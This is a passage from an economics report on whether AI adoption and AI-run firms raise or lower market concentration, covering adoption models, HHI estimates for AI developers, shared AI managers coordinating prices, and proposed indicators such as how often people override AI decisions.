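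Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which AI has a fixed cost. Suppose that cost is $1 million a year, and a large firm has other costs of $100 million while a small one has $10 million. If AI cuts those other costs by 5%, the large firm gains $4 million by adopting it, but the small firm would lose $500,000 and doesn't adopt it. If AI improves and cuts them by 8%, the large firm gains $7 million and the small firm still doesn't adopt it, so the gap between them widens. At 12%, the small firm gains $200,000 by adopting AI and starts to win back customers.

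In Firooz and colleagues' model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Because about 18% of American firms already do, they expect further adoption to reduce concentration. That prediction is a close call, because 15.2% of firms in their simulated economy use AI, almost exactly the peak. They find the same rise and fall when firms can train the AI on their own data, even though large firms have more data. But firms in the model buy AI to help with production, not to make their decisions.

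The evidence on markups is less reassuring. In the bakery example, competition lowered the price of bread until customers received the whole gain. But in the industries that invested most in AI, prices have kept rising relative to costs even though the leading firms have stopped gaining market share, so sellers are evidently keeping some of the benefit.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as using AI. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that inventing AI differs from using it, and that different datasets can lead to different conclusions. This matters for AI-run firms because a café chain that rents an AI manager may never advertise for a machine-learning engineer, so it would look like a company without AI in both studies.

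So far, AI seems to have strengthened the companies that build it more than those that use it. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD working paper, finds that companies that adopted older, non-generative AI didn't gain significantly more market power, but those that patented AI inventions raised their markups faster, particularly in information technology. It also finds many new AI startups, though large companies often buy them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reports that leading firms are hiring a growing share of the AI specialists who change jobs.

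Small firms have made some gains too. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examines all new firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024 and finds that generative AI mainly encouraged small ones to start up. This fits the example of the accountancy practice whose office costs fell. But new firms don't reduce the leader's share unless they win customers. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which studies companies' use of ChatGPT, raises the possibility that the gap between firms could instead widen, even when everyone can use the same models, if larger firms adopt AI earlier and fit it into their work better.

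### Where things stood in late 2026

AI-run firms are still far too small to have a noticeable effect on the labour share. If they paid 10% of their income to workers while other firms paid 50%, they would have to produce 2.5% of the country's income to lower the national labour share by one point. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' largest trial took in $826 in total. AI-assisted firms may have had some effect, but the labour share was already falling decades before generative AI.

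Firms still use AI mostly as an assistant. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26. The 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, so larger firms were more likely to use it. Most used AI to help with tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it. The published summary doesn't report how often people overrule the AI, which would distinguish an AI-run firm.

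The labour share could also fail to show that control had moved to another country. Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* considers a country that imports AI from suppliers that may have market power. Adopting the AI lowers firms' costs, but also the wages of the workers it displaces. If a British café chain paid most of its management premium to an American developer, the payment would count as an import. Britain's national accounts would show neither higher profits nor a much lower labour share, even though the developer had gained money and influence.

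Estimates of concentration among AI developers vary enormously with what researchers count:

| What they count | HHI |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, by developer (2025) | about 490 |
| Use of models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models (2026) | about 1,150 |
| Language-model services (early 2026) | 2,086 |
| AI agents (2026) | at least 2,350 |
| Sales to businesses (end of 2025) | at least 2,770 |

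The two lowest figures are from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so the service probably attracts people who shop around. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of its activity in July 2026. The figure for AI agents is derived from a finding by France's competition authority, reported by PPC Land, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold more than 84% of the world market. The HHI would be lowest if the three companies split that share equally.

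The market for language-model services appears to have become less concentrated, but it is less clear whether it is still highly concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the market's HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 three years later, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The paper calls the market moderately concentrated, but US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points. Far fewer companies rent out computing power than develop models, and the three largest hold 63% of the cloud market.

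None of these figures measures how many companies each developer's models manage. Programmers who compare models every week switch between them easily, but a chain that has run on one model for five years may not.

The people who lead AI companies are less powerful than many earlier tycoons, according to The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* It compared the leading five people in each of 11 waves of technology since the railways by their wealth, their control over their companies, and the companies' revenue, workforce and market value. Henry Ford came first. His family owned all of his company, which employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925. Jeff Bezos came fourth, and Elon Musk came eighth, mostly because of his work in cars and rockets. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google were all in the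 bottom half.

The ranking is useful evidence about the present, but it would give poor warning that control was concentrating. Tycoons score higher for having more employees, so an owner with a million AI workers and no human staff would score nothing for workforce. Amodei also scores lower because he owns only a small stake, although a company set up by Anthropic's co-founders holds most of the votes.

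### Ten firms, one model

Concentration can also look low or high depending on whether firms that share an AI manager count as separate. Suppose ten firms each have 10% of a market, and six of them let the same developer's model run them. If the six count as separate firms, the market barely qualifies as moderately concentrated. If they count as one, its HHI is more than twice the threshold for high concentration:

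ten separate firms: 10 × 10² = 1,000

six under common control: 60² + 4 × 10² = 3,600 + 400 = 4,000

If the other four firms used a rival developer's model, the second figure would be 5,200, though the market would still have ten owners and ten brands.

The truth may lie in between. Let w be the extent to which the six firms act as one, from 0 for full independence to 1 for complete coordination. The HHI is then:

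1,000 + 3,000 × w

The market becomes highly concentrated once w passes about 0.27, so even fairly weak coordination would matter.

Economists make a similar adjustment when the same investors own shares in competing companies. Vanguard and BlackRock, which manage money for millions of savers, hold growing stakes in many companies. Kwon and colleagues still count those companies separately, because they know of no strong evidence that such companies directly coordinate their production. By that standard, using the same AI model wouldn't be enough to count companies as one either. Companies can share a supplier, such as an accounting firm, and still compete fiercely.

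But an AI manager is much more involved in a company than a shareholder is. A fund votes on directors once a year, whereas the AI may set every price every day, so shared pricing software is a closer precedent. Adams and others, cited by Firooz and colleagues, find that large firms are more likely to let AI set prices, and that firms that do so grow faster and charge higher markups. The higher markups could be a sign of coordination, but they could also mean that each firm has become better at judging what its customers will pay.

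The six firms could reasonably count as one for a decision such as pricing if the developer could change that decision in all of them at once and their owners probably wouldn't stop it. The override rate and how hard it would be to switch to another model would help show whether the owners would intervene. The way the developer uses data is also evidence. If the model has access to one firm's planned discounts when it sets another's prices, the two firms are hardly independent, even if nobody intended them to cooperate.

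A staggered update would be a good test. If the developer releases a new version to three of the six firms a month before the others, and prices rise only at those three, the update probably caused the increase. Researchers could then look at firms that run their own copies of an open-weight model. If these firms also raise prices together, the problem is that copies of one model make similar decisions, and it would remain even if no developer could control them.

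The number of firms to count may depend on the decision. At the lamp shop, the AI set almost all the prices, but the founder decided about the bank loan and the warehouse. If the six firms divided decisions this way, they might count as one firm for pricing and six for investment, a difference that a single HHI would not show.

### What to watch

Each of the four kinds of concentration needs its own indicator, and a rise in any of them could have causes other than AI management. The most convincing evidence would be a faster rise in concentration than before, mainly in industries where AI-run firms have become common, and only after those firms arrived. Statistical agencies can't yet check this because they don't record which firms are AI-run. The Census Bureau could start cheaply by adding a question to its survey about who or what makes the final decision on prices, hiring and large purchases.

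| Kind of concentration | Indicator | Data source | Latest value | Would support AI management as the cause | Would weaken that claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms sell a product | Largest firms' share of sales in each industry | Economic Census, IRS | Top 1% of corporations: 80% of sales (2018) | AI-run firms take sales from others, and shares rise faster where they are common | Shares rise as fast in industries that people still run, or small newcomers gain |
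| Few developers supply the AI | HHI of developers, weighted by the sales of the firms their models run | None yet; usage and revenue estimates are the nearest | About 490 to more than 2,770 for AI in general | One developer's models run more and more firms, which rarely switch | Firms switch often or run their own copies of open-weight models |
| Few people own the capital | Employee pay as a share of national income; richest households' share of company stock | National accounts, Federal Reserve data on household wealth | Manufacturing payroll: down 16 points as a share of value added (1982–2012) | Pay's share falls because AI-run firms with few staff enter and grow, and few households own them | Pay's share falls just as much in human-run firms, or the new firms have millions of owners |
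| AI systems hold control | Share of output from firms where people change no more than a few per cent of the AI's decisions | None yet; a Census Bureau survey could ask | Probably close to zero; 18% of firms use AI at all | That share rises, and owners fail to reverse decisions they dislike | AI use spreads, but people still make most large decisions |
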